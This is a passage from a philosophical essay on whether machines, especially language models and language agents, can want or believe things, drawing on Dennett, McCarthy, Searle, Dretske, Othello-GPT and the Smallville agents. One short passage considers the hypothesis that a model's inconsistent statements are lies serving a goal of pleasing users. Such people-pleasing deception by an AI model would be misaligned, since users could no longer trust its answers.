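*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* makes a similar point about desires in general. An agent can learn new beliefs from the world, but it can get a new desire only from desires it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. The desire doesn't have to be felt. On this account, it matters more how many situations a desire can direct behaviour in. A rabbit's hunger produces a desire to eat salad when the rabbit believes there is salad nearby, and it produces other desires elsewhere. The chess program AlphaZero has a much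 narrower goal. It arranges pieces on a board but never tries to persuade anyone to play. A machine assigned the goal of making paperclips could act on it in far more situations, and would even take up chess if it concluded that beating AlphaZero would help.

Being made for a purpose can't be the crucial difference between computers and living things, although Boden and the biologists could answer that human hunger evolved without anyone intending it, while a programmer writes a program with a purpose in mind. Suppose a laboratory made a bacterium out of nonliving chemicals, exactly like a natural one, in order to clean up an oil spill. It would be an artefact with an assigned job, but it would also have to feed and repair itself, and anyone who thinks that natural bacteria have goals would have no reason to deny that this one does. Maturana and Varela accepted that people could in principle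 design and make a living system, so what matters on their view must be how a system works now, not who made it or why.

The remaining difference is that a bacterium's existence depends on reaching food, while an agent's existence may not depend on whether anyone publishes its article. It is hard to see why wanting something should require that one's existence depend on it. A dying woman may want her grandchildren to be happy after her death, though their happiness then can't keep her alive or meet any need of hers. Boden could say that the woman would never have cared about them without a human need for love and belonging. This may well explain where her desire came from, but the laboratory bacterium suggests that origins don't determine whether something can want. A biologist could say instead that the woman is still alive, and that only living things can care about anything, but that second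 claim is the one in dispute.

The claim is easier to defend if desire requires feeling. Boden thought that a computer's goals "are empty of feeling" (quoted in The New York Times, *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88*, 2025). Heylighen argues that to have a feeling is to experience a situation as good or bad for one's own life, which requires a body that the situation can harm. If he is right, an agent on a server can't want anything in the felt sense. It could still have motivation in the functional sense, which doesn't require that it can be harmed.

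## The view that being predictable from beliefs and desires is enough

Some philosophers, called interpretationists, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to make sense of its behaviour. On this view, a machine could want something without being alive or conscious, so they think it is a mistake to look for a missing ingredient such as feeling or a body to maintain. Daniel Dennett, who gave the best-known defence of the view, argued in *True Believers* (1981) that any system whose behaviour people can predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

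### Three ways to predict a machine

Dennett describes three strategies, or stances, for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the laws of physics, what the thing is made of and what is acting on it. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell from the face of an alarm clock when it will ring, without knowing whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. But they would need the physical stance to predict what the clock would do if it were filled with liquid helium.

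The intentional stance treats the thing being predicted as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, then what it ought to want, and expects it to do whatever would further its desires if its beliefs were true. By default, the predictor assumes that the agent believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie that the agent had good reason to trust.

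| System | Physical stance | Design stance | Intentional stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat set to 20 degrees | A metal strip bends as it cools and closes a circuit | The heating comes on when the room is colder than the setting | It wants the room at 20 and thinks the room is colder, so it turns the heating on |
| Spell-checker | Voltages change and shapes appear on a screen | The known word with the highest score appears | It wants the right word and thinks the writer meant "the", so it suggests "the" |
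| Chess program | Voltages change and shapes appear on a screen | The move that scores highest after a search of possible continuations appears | It wants to win and sees that taking the knight would cost it a rook, so it leaves the knight alone |

The intentional stance gives the same prediction as the design stance for the thermostat, only in more words, but it can give a worse one for the spell-checker. A rational agent that wanted to find the writer's word and could see the sentence would change "acress" in "versatile acress" to "actress", but a program that counts only single words chooses "across". Someone could correct the prediction by saying that the program knows about only one word at a time, but they would have to look at the design to learn that.

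The intentional stance becomes more useful for prediction with the chess program. Predicting its moves from the design stance requires carrying out the program's search, which nobody can do in their head. An opponent who assumes that the program wants to win can ignore most of the legal moves and consider perhaps half a dozen. When one move is clearly best, the opponent can predict it without seeing the code, and the same prediction will hold for a program with a different design. Similarly, anyone who knows that the agent is trying to publish an article can predict that it will try something else if the editor doesn't reply, even if no programmer wrote a rule for that case.

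Dennett requires the intentional stance to yield predictions that people didn't already have, because otherwise it could seem too easy to apply. Someone could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and so predict that it will stay put. But the speaker already knew that the lectern wouldn't move, and chose the belief and the desire to fit.

### What a Martian would miss

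The chess example suggests that people need the intentional stance only because they can't calculate fast enough. The philosopher Robert Nozick pressed this objection by imagining Martians clever enough to predict human behaviour from the movements of particles. To them, people would be like thermostats. If being a believer depends on how useful the stance is, people might be believers from one point of view and not from another.

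Dennett answers that people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact. Suppose a Martian predicts every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. Countless other movements, by him or by another broker, would have had the same effect on the market. If the Martian doesn't see this, it has missed a real pattern, however accurate its prediction.

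In another of Dennett's examples, a woman tells her husband on the phone that he may bring his boss home to dinner and should pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that within the hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only after calculating things like how the car will brake at a junction five miles away. The human's shortcut works because the husband would probably have got home with the wine even if the traffic had been different.

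This is a good answer to the charge that beliefs exist only in the observer's interpretation, because the pattern would be there whether or not anybody noticed it. But Dennett makes a stronger claim, that having a belief or desire is nothing more than fitting such a pattern.

### A thermostat with three beliefs

Two years before Dennett's paper appeared, John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had credited a thermostat with beliefs. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) distinguishes legitimate attributions from useful ones. Attributing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people to understand, predict or repair the machine. McCarthy thought that attributing beliefs to a simple thermostat was legitimate but only slightly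 useful, and admitted that he was doing it partly "as a provocation".

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heating off when the room is a degree above the setting and on when it is a degree below. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no beliefs about the weather or who won the battle of Waterloo.

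McCarthy had a general method for checking such attributions. Let B(s, p) mean that a machine in state s believes the sentence p, and let β(W, M, B) mean that B is a reasonably good account of what machine M believes in world W. M then believes p when it is in state s if

B(s, p) is true for every B that satisfies β(W, M, B).

A good account should give the machine beliefs that are fairly consistent, include some of their own obvious consequences and change in response to observations. It should also explain as much of the machine's behaviour as possible by the rule that the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals. If two accounts explain the same behaviour, McCarthy prefers the one with fewer beliefs, so he ascribes none to a stone that does nothing.

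McCarthy thought that attributing beliefs to a program could be worthwhile even for someone with a complete listing of it. The program's current state might be hard to observe, and a simulation might run a billion times too slowly. Any number of simulations may still not establish a general truth about what the program will do. Faults are also often easier to find by asking which false belief would explain them. When the upstairs of his house got too hot, McCarthy wondered whether a thermostat there believed it was too cold. In fact, the controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water and "couldn't" because a valve was stuck.

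### Searle's objection to the thermostat

Searle used McCarthy's thermostat against AI researchers in his 1980 paper on the Chinese room. He openly assumed that the study of the mind begins with facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and concluded that any theory that denies this is false. Real beliefs can be nervous or confident, dogmatic or superstitious, and Searle thought it absurd to say this of a piece of metal on a wall. If McCarthy were right, Searle argued, there would be minds everywhere, even in telephones and livers, and McCarthy's theory would fail to explain what distinguishes minds from other things.

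McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that he had never said all machines have beliefs, and that he attributed beliefs only where this was the best way to express what somebody knew about a system. For example, an adult might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, but there is no comparable reason to attribute beliefs to a telephone. McCarthy had also pointed out in 1979 that it is hard to find beliefs to attribute to a car, even though a car is more complex than a thermostat. His theory therefore does distinguish things with beliefs from things without, but it counts thermostats among the things with beliefs, which Searle rejects.

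McCarthy defended ascribing beliefs to thermostats by comparing them to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody needs a number system to describe an empty box or a box with one thing in it, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be worse. The comparison helps if simple cases of belief obey the same rules as complicated ones. Zero obeys the rules of addition, but McCarthy acknowledged that a thermostat does no reasoning. Its beliefs never combine to produce another belief, so it is at best a minimal case of belief.

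The forum post *web of properties bleggs rubes thermostats and beliefs* treats the dispute as one about definitions that people could settle by distinguishing "human-like beliefs" from "simplified beliefs". McCarthy had made a similar proposal in *Themes from John Searle* (1987), where he called the states of an electric blanket's thermostat "weak mental qualities". He meant internal states that correlate with behaviour in some of the ways a person's mental states do. This is close to motivation in the functional sense.

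New labels would end the argument about thermostats, but not about more sophisticated machines. McCarthy imagined a heating system that adjusts each room to suit whoever is in it. A parent might warn a child that if she carries her grandfather's pipe into her room, the system will think he is there and heat it to his liking. There is no obvious point between the electric blanket and this system at which weak beliefs become real ones, and McCarthy wrote that he wasn't clear about the difference.

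Dennett describes what changes as a system becomes more complex, starting with a simple thermostat that has no concept of heat. If someone connected it to a float in a water tank instead of a temperature sensor, the same states would control the water level. Dennett then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear for complaints, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December will be cold. It also shops around for fuel and checks the draught-proofing. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything except keeping a room warm, so there is more reason to say that its internal states are about the room's temperature.

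Searle would say that adding more "as if" belief never produces real belief. Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, answered with the example of a spider. Biologists might find one state of its nervous system that tracks where a fly is in the web, and others that correspond to the best and second-best routes to it. On Searle's view, these states are about the fly only if the spider is conscious, but Searle admitted he had no idea whether fleas or crabs are conscious. So the biologists would not know whether their description was literally true.

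That result is awkward, but it doesn't refute Searle, because a sharp line can exist even if nobody knows how to find it. The spider does show that his distinction would be of little use in science, since the biologists would predict the spider's movements in the same way whichever side of the line it was on.

### Pure and supplemented interpretationism

Interpretationists disagree about the simplest cases. *AI Wellbeing* uses a distinction from the philosopher William Child. *Pure* interpretationism holds that anything people can interpret as having certain beliefs has those beliefs, while *supplemented* interpretationism adds a further condition. The paper's example is a thermometer, which some pure versions would count as having beliefs and desires. According to the paper, Dennett avoids this result by requiring that attributing beliefs and desires to a system explain it better than treating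 it as a physical object or an artefact.

A pure interpretationist could say that a spell-checker believes the writer meant "the" and wants to suggest it. The spell-checker comparison would then fail at its first step, the claim that a spell-checker wants nothing. A supplemented interpretationist can agree with nearly everyone else that the spell-checker has no desires, because its design explains everything it does. But this reason doesn't apply to an agent whose goal best explains its behaviour.

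Dennett's text fits neither label perfectly. He excludes the lectern because the intentional stance adds no power to predict what it will do, but he goes "along with the gag" of giving a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs. McCarthy thought Dennett's conditions were too strict. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he compared them to starting the number system with 2 to convince sceptics that numbers are useful. He also suggested that the intentional stance may be a kind of design stance, because a system with limited information and computing power has to be organised in certain ways to achieve its goals.

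The supplemented version needs a standard for what makes one explanation better than another. If "better" means easier for a particular person to use, the objection about the clever Martians applies again, and a thermostat might have beliefs for a child but not for a heating engineer. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett asks a related question in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. He asks why we shouldn't always prefer chemical explanations, since they rest on wider and deeper principles than explanations by belief and desire.

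Bennett answers that explaining behaviour by a goal is justified when the goal unites many pieces of behaviour that no single mechanism explains. A thermostat fails this condition because one mechanism explains everything it does to keep a room warm. An animal looking for food may dig, climb, wait or follow a scent, and each of these may involve a different mechanism. This is a fact about the animal and doesn't depend on how clever the observer is. However, as with Abel and colleagues' frames, somebody must decide what counts as a single mechanism.

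### Who is Marion Starlight?

Language models produce much richer behaviour than thermostats. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) begin with the view that a language model, like a library or a photocopier, passes on what people have written and has no beliefs or desires of its own. They call this view bibliotechnism and offer a substantial defence of it.

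A photocopy of the word "Shakespeare" refers to the poet, even if the page blew into the photocopier by accident, because a chain of causes connects it with something a person wrote. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a language model's sentences can get their meaning in the same way, even if nobody has written them before. The model takes its words from human text, and it produces intelligible sentences because its training text was intelligible. If it had been trained on gibberish, it would produce gibberish. By contrast, if the wind happened to blow sand into the shape of a sentence, the marks would mean nothing.

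New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but if nobody had used it for him before, it can't have inherited that reference from the training text. On a standard theory, introducing a new name requires an intention to refer to someone. If GPT-4 had such an intention, that would explain how the name came to refer to Robespierre.

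Defenders of bibliotechnism could try to find the intention in some person instead, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people who rated the model's answers during training might have supplied it. But the authors expect that models without this training could do the task well enough to raise the same puzzle.
- The developers might have intended the model's words to refer to things. But a team could build an identical model just to measure how probable sentences are, and its text would seem equally meaningful.
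- The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever the text describes. But a random process could have produced the same prompt.
- Readers might give the name its reference. The authors find this the most promising reply, but a simple version would make the wind's sentence meaningful too. A more careful version seems to imply that a frog is speaking English if it makes a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain.

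The argument is ingenious, but it depends on the intuition that "Marion Starlight" really does refer to Robespierre, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with people who deny this. Alternatively, the name may just refer to whoever fits the surrounding sentences, which get their meaning from the training text and together roughly describe Robespierre. This view must explain how a name can acquire a reference without anyone intending it, and Lederman and Mahowald are right that this would require a new theory of names. The example therefore supports attributing intentions to language models, but not strongly.

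They also have a more direct argument that doesn't depend on names. For interpretationists, they write, beliefs and desires explain behaviour well if the resulting predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to derive. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model may then say that Lu teaches students and reads French. Calculating this from the model's internal numbers would be very hard, but it is easy to predict if we assume the model believes what it was told. If the model contradicted itself on every subject, attributing beliefs to it would produce bad predictions, and interpretationists would stop doing so.

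Those examples are mostly about belief. *AI Wellbeing* gives a better example of desire, from a simulated town called Smallville whose residents are language agents. One agent began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans. Without the goal, little connects these conversations or explains why a party gradually took shape. Bennett's condition requires this kind of unity, and the intentional stance would lead people to expect it.

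### Can a useful description be false?

The main objection to interpretationism is that a description can be useful without being true. Sailors can navigate by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth, although there is no such sphere. An electrician told Dennett that lightning "always wants to find the best way to ground" and used this idea to protect Dennett's water pump, but few people would conclude that lightning wants anything.

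Lederman and Mahowald's criteria deal with the lightning fairly well. Lederman and Mahowald discuss the similar case of an apple that falls because it "wants" to reach the ground. Nobody has an independent way to tell when an apple wants to fall, so the desire predicts very little that gravity doesn't predict better. The sphere of stars is a harder case because its predictions are accurate and easy to derive. But taken literally, it is clearly false, because it requires a large object that astronomers have found doesn't exist. An interpretationist can say that "the agent wants to publish the article" describes how the agent will behave in many different circumstances, not a hidden object, so if the agent does behave that way, no part of the claim can be false.

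*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* rejects that conclusion. It calls the intentional stance a pragmatic strategy "without any metaphysical implication" and holds that claims about real intentionality in machines need independent support. People can use the stance this way, but Dennett went further in 1981, when he said that reliable predictability was all there is to being a believer.

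The paper also gives reasons to distrust people's first impressions. In an experiment by Heider and Simmel, people who watched an animation of triangles and circles saw a story of pursuit, fear and escape. Users of ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, credited it with understanding. Interpretationists can accept all this because they judge an attribution by how well it predicts behavior, not by how natural it feels. Lederman and Mahowald say that someone who took ELIZA for a person would be wrong, since treating it as a table of stock replies predicts its mistakes better.

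A different worry is that incompatible descriptions might work equally well, in which case they could hardly all be true. Searle claimed in Scientific American that the symbols in the Chinese room could equally well stand for moves in a chess game or predictions about the stock market. McCarthy (1989), in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, replied that code-breakers know better. Suppose someone enciphers an English message by replacing each letter of the alphabet with another. There are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys, so it takes log₂(26!) ≈ 88 bits of information to identify the right one. A letter could carry log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits, but in English it carries only about one, which leaves 3.7 bits to help the code-breaker. The message should therefore have only one sensible solution once it is longer than about

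88 / 3.7 ≈ 24 letters,

which is close to McCarthy's own figure of 20. McCarthy thought the same would be true of beliefs and goals. If one set accounts for a large and varied body of behaviour, finding a very different set that does so too is about as likely as all the air in a room collecting at one end. The comparison is only rough, since nobody has a formula for the redundancy of behaviour. Dennett allowed that two interpretations might occasionally tie, and held that there would then be no fact about which was right.

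Even a unique interpretation might be false. McCarthy thought it "optional" to say that a system really has the beliefs, but added that people have no better basis for attributing mental states to one another. Searle would disagree, because he thought the similarity of other people's brains to his own was a further reason to attribute mental states to them. And even if behaviour were the only evidence of beliefs, it wouldn't follow that beliefs consist in behaviour, just as it doesn't follow that extinct animals were fossils because fossils are the only evidence of them.

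Elizabeth's online friend "Alan" tests this view, because she could predict his messages quite well by treating him as a friendly program, although there was no program, only Fred writing them. An interpretationist can reply that the wider pattern gives the right answer, since Fred's beliefs and desires explain more, such as why Alan never writes while Fred is sitting an exam.

A machine with no Fred behind it is a harder case. Suppose a program only looked up its replies in a table that contained a sensible answer for every possible hour-long conversation. Unlike ELIZA, it would make no revealing mistakes, and the only practical way to predict its replies would be to treat it as a speaker with beliefs. A pure interpretationist therefore has to accept that it has beliefs. Most people would say that it doesn't, because it never works anything out, which suggests that what happens inside a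 system matters as well as how it behaves.

Nobody could build that table. If the user makes 20 remarks in an hour, and each could be any of a million sentences, the table needs (10⁶)²⁰ = 10¹²⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real machine that behaved as well would have to produce its replies in a way that needs far less storage. Dennett similarly said that his apparently shallow test "puts a severe constraint on the internal constitution of a genuine believer". If so, being predictable from beliefs and desires over a wide enough range is strong evidence of rich internal organisation. But someone can accept that evidence and still hold that the organisation, rather than the predictability, makes it true that a system wants something.

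## The view that the right internal states are enough

Representationalists hold that to want something, such as tea, is to have an internal state that represents having it and plays the causal role of a desire. On this view, the imaginary table of replies would have no desires, however well people could predict its remarks, because it has no internal state that represents a goal and guides what it says. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *AI Wellbeing* quotes an estimate that most philosophers of mind probably accept some form of representationalism about belief.

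A belief and a desire can have the same content, so a state's causal role has to determine which of the two it is. The philosopher Jerry Fodor set three conditions for beliefs and desires. They must have content that people can assess, for example as true or false, and they must have causal powers. They must also mostly fit the generalisations of everyday psychology, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want.

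### Four accounts of content

Representationalists also have to explain what makes a state about tea and not about coffee, or about nothing. On an *informational* account, a state represents something only if it carries information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. The American philosopher Fred Dretske required certainty. For him, a state s carries the information that p only if, given suitable background conditions,

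P(p | s) = 1.

Others require only that s make p more probable, so that P(p | s) > P(p). A spell-checker's word list meets this weaker condition. Few of the 187 strings one edit away from "teh" are English words, but nearly every string on the list is, so a string found there is much more likely to be a word.

A language model carries far more information than a spell-checker. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small separate program they train to read some fact off the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a text. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), mention probes for grammatical number and tense, among other things.

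On a *causal* account, a state is about whatever causes it in the right way. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a language model's states have a causal link with cats, since cats caused people to write about cats and developers trained the model on the text. This is a fair answer to people who say that a model trained only on text has no connection with the world. But such a link can't be enough on its own, because Norvig's table has the same kind of link with tea. The word "tea" is in the table because people wrote it, and they wrote it partly because there is tea.

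Causal accounts also have trouble with mistakes. Norvig's program lists every string in its source text, so a misprint such as "teh" would get an entry too. If entries stand for whatever causes them, they stand for words *or misprints*, and the list is never wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains this "disjunction problem" with a state that either a dog or a blow to the head can cause. Fodor's solution was that the mistaken causal link depends on the correct one, but not the reverse. Misprints get onto the list only because the program collects words, but it would still collect words if nobody made misprints. On this account, the entries stand for words, and "teh" is an error.

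*Structural* accounts require the relations among a system's states to match the relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. The word list does this only for frequency, where "the" is more common than "ten" and has a higher count. Nothing in the list puts tea closer to coffee than to gravel. Language models have much richer structure. In experiments that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples pairing the names of shades of red with the numbers computers use for colours. The model, which had learned only from text, could then name shades of blue from their numbers. But different things can share a structure, so Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone may not determine what a state is about.

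*Teleosemantic* accounts derive content from function, and function from a history of selection or learning. Toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects. That state helped their ancestors catch flies, so its function, and hence its content, concerns such objects. Norvig's list has a function only because he gave it one, since the program never keeps or drops an entry according to whether it led to a good suggestion. Training a language model does change its network according to results.

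| Account | What makes a state about something | Spell-checker's word list | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | It makes the thing more probable | Yes, for which strings are words | Yes, for many features of a text and its subject |
| Causal | The thing causes it in the right way | Yes, through what people wrote | Yes, through what people wrote |
| Structural | Its relations to other states match those in the world | Only for how common words are | Yes, for colours, directions and places |
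| Teleosemantic | Selection or learning gave it the job of tracking the thing | No, only the programmer's purpose | Arguably, through training |

A spell-checker can therefore pass some tests for representation without wanting anything.

### Why Dretske denied that calculators add

Dretske argued in *Machines and the mental* (1985) that computers don't even do arithmetic. He admitted that he lacked many skills, but none that a rational agent must have, whereas he thought the most sophisticated computers did lack something essential. He also warned that if we accept that a calculator can add, we have no reason to expect other mental abilities to remain beyond machines.

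Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, held that computers don't truly process numerical information, because symbols are information only if they matter to the thing manipulating them. A calculator shows "5" after someone types "2 + 3" because its circuits respond to certain voltages. If everyone agreed that "2" stood for nine, the calculator would go through the same states. By this reasoning, a spell-checker doesn't correct spelling.

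Searle also denied that calculators add, but his reason was that computation depends on an observer. Dretske objects that the meanings of the symbols don't affect what happens inside the machine, which leaves open the possibility of a different machine in which they do.

The philosopher Robert Cummins takes the opposite view of calculators in *Interpretational Semantics*, writing that "to add is to be described by the plus function". On his view, a machine adds if people can match its inputs with numbers m and n, and its output with s, so that s = m + n every time. This is closer to how people talk, and it matters little whether we say that calculators "add". Desires are different, because people use them to explain behaviour. A woman walks to the kitchen because she has a state that is about tea, and if what it was about made no difference, it couldn't explain where she went. Dretske's requirement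 is therefore reasonable for desires, even if it is too strict for addition.

### How a rat's brain state gets a job

In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske proposed a way for meaning to do some work. Stich illustrates it with a rat in a Skinner box, where pressing a bar produces food when a light is on:

1. The rat has a perceptual state, C, that indicates that the light is on. At first, C has no effect on whether the rat presses the bar.
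2. The rat gets food by pressing the bar when the light is on, and this conditions it, so that C comes to cause pressing.
3. C now causes pressing *because* it indicates the light. Indicating the light has become its function, so C represents the light.
4. C also shapes what the rat does, which makes it a belief, or at least a "proto-belief".

Nobody had to interpret C to give it this content. C can also be wrong. If a loud noise triggers it in the dark, the rat presses the bar and gets nothing, and C has failed to perform its function. C's content doesn't include noise, because noise played no part in the conditioning. Dretske considered this capacity for error essential. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan quotes his remark that only a system that can misrepresent has, in its power to get things right, "something approximating meaning".

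C doesn't fully explain why the rat presses the bar, though. A rat that had just eaten might see the light and ignore the bar, and food wouldn't have conditioned a rat that had never been hungry. The example shows how learning could produce a belief in an animal that already wants something.

### Does training do the same for a network?

Developers train a language model by giving it the start of a text, such as "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", and checking the probability p that it assigns to the word that actually follows, "way". The usual measure of error, or loss, is

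L = −ln p.

If p is 0.2, the loss is about 1.6, and if p is 0.5, it is about 0.7. The training software then adjusts the strength w of each connection in the network slightly, in the direction that reduces the loss:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w.

Here η is the size of the step, and ∂L/∂w is how quickly the loss rises as w rises. If some internal state indicates a fact that helps with prediction, the software will tend to strengthen that state's influence on the output because of what the state indicates, very much as happened with C.

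Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that training can give a network's states functions in the way teleosemantic accounts require. Mutations are random and changes to the weights aren't, but they think this difference from evolution is irrelevant. That seems right, since conditioning a rat doesn't involve random mutation either.

It is less clear what the trained states are about. The first phase of training rewards only the prediction of text, so perhaps the states' function is only to track patterns in text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world could be a means of predicting text, since some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words in a physics textbook. A similar doubt arises for animals. In the rat, C indicated the light, but it also indicated that pressing the bar would bring food. If such ambiguity shows that a network represents nothing, it also shows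 that rats represent nothing.

The rat differs from the network because food was good for it, while a network gains nothing from a lower loss. If symbols can matter to a system only when something is at stake for it, training doesn't make them matter, and Dretske's view starts to resemble Boden's. But in the rat example, C gets its content from the way it came to control behaviour, and training appears to meet that condition.

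Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the same weights as a trained model. The two networks would give the same answer to every question, but under this condition the random one would represent nothing, because its states would have no history of learning. Anyone who concluded from the laboratory-made bacterium that a system's origins don't determine what it can want will find this hard to accept.

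### A game board inside a network

Goldstein and Levinstein's main example of a representation in a language model is Othello-GPT. In Othello, players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no information about the rules or the board. It learned to produce legal moves. The researchers trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or blank, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

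If the activations recorded only the moves, a powerful enough probe might have learned the rules of Othello and computed the board itself. To test this, the researchers edited the activations to change a square's recorded colour, and the model's predictions changed to match the edited board. The model also did equally well on games from the quarter of possible openings that the researchers had left out of its training. This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the board.

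But the rules of Othello are a kind of grammar for lists of moves, as Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge, so the board needn't be anything outside the text. Their other examples are less open to this objection. Gurnee and Tegmark could read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2, a model trained on text. Researchers who traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, found that it activates features for a rhyming word before it writes the line leading up to that word. They also found that the same core features respond to a concept whether it is expressed in English, French or Chinese.

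Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. At first it memorised the examples, scoring 100% on those and badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method of placing the numbers on a circle and adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. These add up to 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, which is 2 o'clock. This discovery explains how the network works, but the structure alone doesn't make its states about numbers rather than musical notes, because the 12 semitones of an octave form the same kind of circle.

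Some results are evidence against tidy representations. Later researchers suggested that Othello-GPT chooses moves using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few simple principles. Models that had learned that A is B sometimes failed to conclude that B is A. These failures and many of the successes come from older models, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Does a chatbot want anything for long?

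A network could represent an Othello board perfectly without caring who wins. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore treat action as a separate question and ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them.

Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments by Mei and colleagues with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing. After playing the responder, the older version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers as proposer. GPT-4 didn't change its offers, but after playing the proposer it asked for less as responder. Goldstein and Levinstein think these shifts suggest an ability to use game theory with other agents. The shifts are weak evidence of a goal, since a model could also produce them by imitating how people write after they have seen both sides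 of a bargain.

Goldstein and Levinstein find coding agents more striking. These systems break a large job into parts, write code across several files, run tests and try again when a plan fails. But they also note that users set the agents' goals, that each session begins without memory of the last, and that an agent's training, its instructions and the user's request may conflict. They take most seriously the objection that a small change in wording can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see all its behaviour as serving one goal.

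One answer they consider is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so the one playing chess wants to win while the one writing a poem has no interest in chess. This is reasonable because a desire needn't last. A child who wants an ice cream for only ten minutes still wants it. Their other suggestion is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its inconsistent statements are lies. This needs independent evidence, because almost any reply could be an attempt to please somebody.

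Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but that the evidence on whether the models have beliefs and desires is inconclusive. They expect the question to be easier for representationalists to settle than for interpretationists, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model.

### A sentence that reads "You desire that P"

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a bolder case for language agents, because an agent's goals can be stored in plain English. Their main example is Smallville, the simulated town with the Valentine's Day party. Park and colleagues built it in 2023 using GPT-3.5. Each resident had a file, or "memory stream", of English sentences recording what it had observed. The language model scored these memories for importance, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for each day, which the agent could revise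 as things happened.

On Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's account, a resident believes something if its memory stream contains a sentence saying so, and desires P if the stream contains "You desire that P". They argue that such sentences meet Fodor's three conditions: they have content, they affect what the resident does, and people can work out its behaviour from them. Fodor thought that people think in an inner code, a "language of thought", and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write of the residents that "their language of thought is English!"

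Smallville is old by the standards of late 2026. Its residents could act only inside a text simulation, while current agents use code editors, web browsers and file systems, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. These agents are much better examples of persistence. However, Smallville's residents carried their memories from one day to the next, which is one advantage over agents that start every session afresh.

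An obvious objection is that the sentence "You desire that P" has only derived intentionality, like the word "the" on a spell-checker's menu. If someone added "You desire that the text be right" to a spell-checker's files, the program would ignore it and would still not want anything.

The spell-checker example shows that the sentence alone isn't enough, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't claim that it is. In Smallville, the sentence also affects the resident's plans. Cappelen and Dever also deny that borrowed meaning disqualifies a belief. When Alex thinks that quarks come in three colours, her thought may get its content from English sentences she learned from other people. If so, some of people's own beliefs get their content from outside them, and there is no reason to hold a machine to a higher standard.

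That reply is good but incomplete, because Alex also understands the sentence. A note saying "buy milk" gets a forgetful man to the shop only because he can read it, and in Smallville the reader is the language model. Whether the stored sentence is the agent's own desire therefore depends on whether the model's internal states have content of their own. The English file makes an agent easier to inspect, but it doesn't answer that harder question about the network. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves doubt that a language model on its own has desires stable enough for it to count as an agent.

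They also consider a marionette whose movements could be as complex as a person's. It has no beliefs, because the explanation of each movement depends on the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. They suggest that a system has a mind of its own only if its behaviour doesn't need this kind of explanation. The condition rightly excludes "Alan", because Fred composed all of Alan's messages, but it doesn't exclude the party planner, because nobody at a keyboard was deciding whom it should invite.

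### Going the whole hog

Cappelen and Dever think that all this attention to theories and internal states starts in the wrong place. Their positive argument begins with what people can observe:

1. ChatGPT understands and answers questions. Asked for the capital of France, it tells people that it is Paris.
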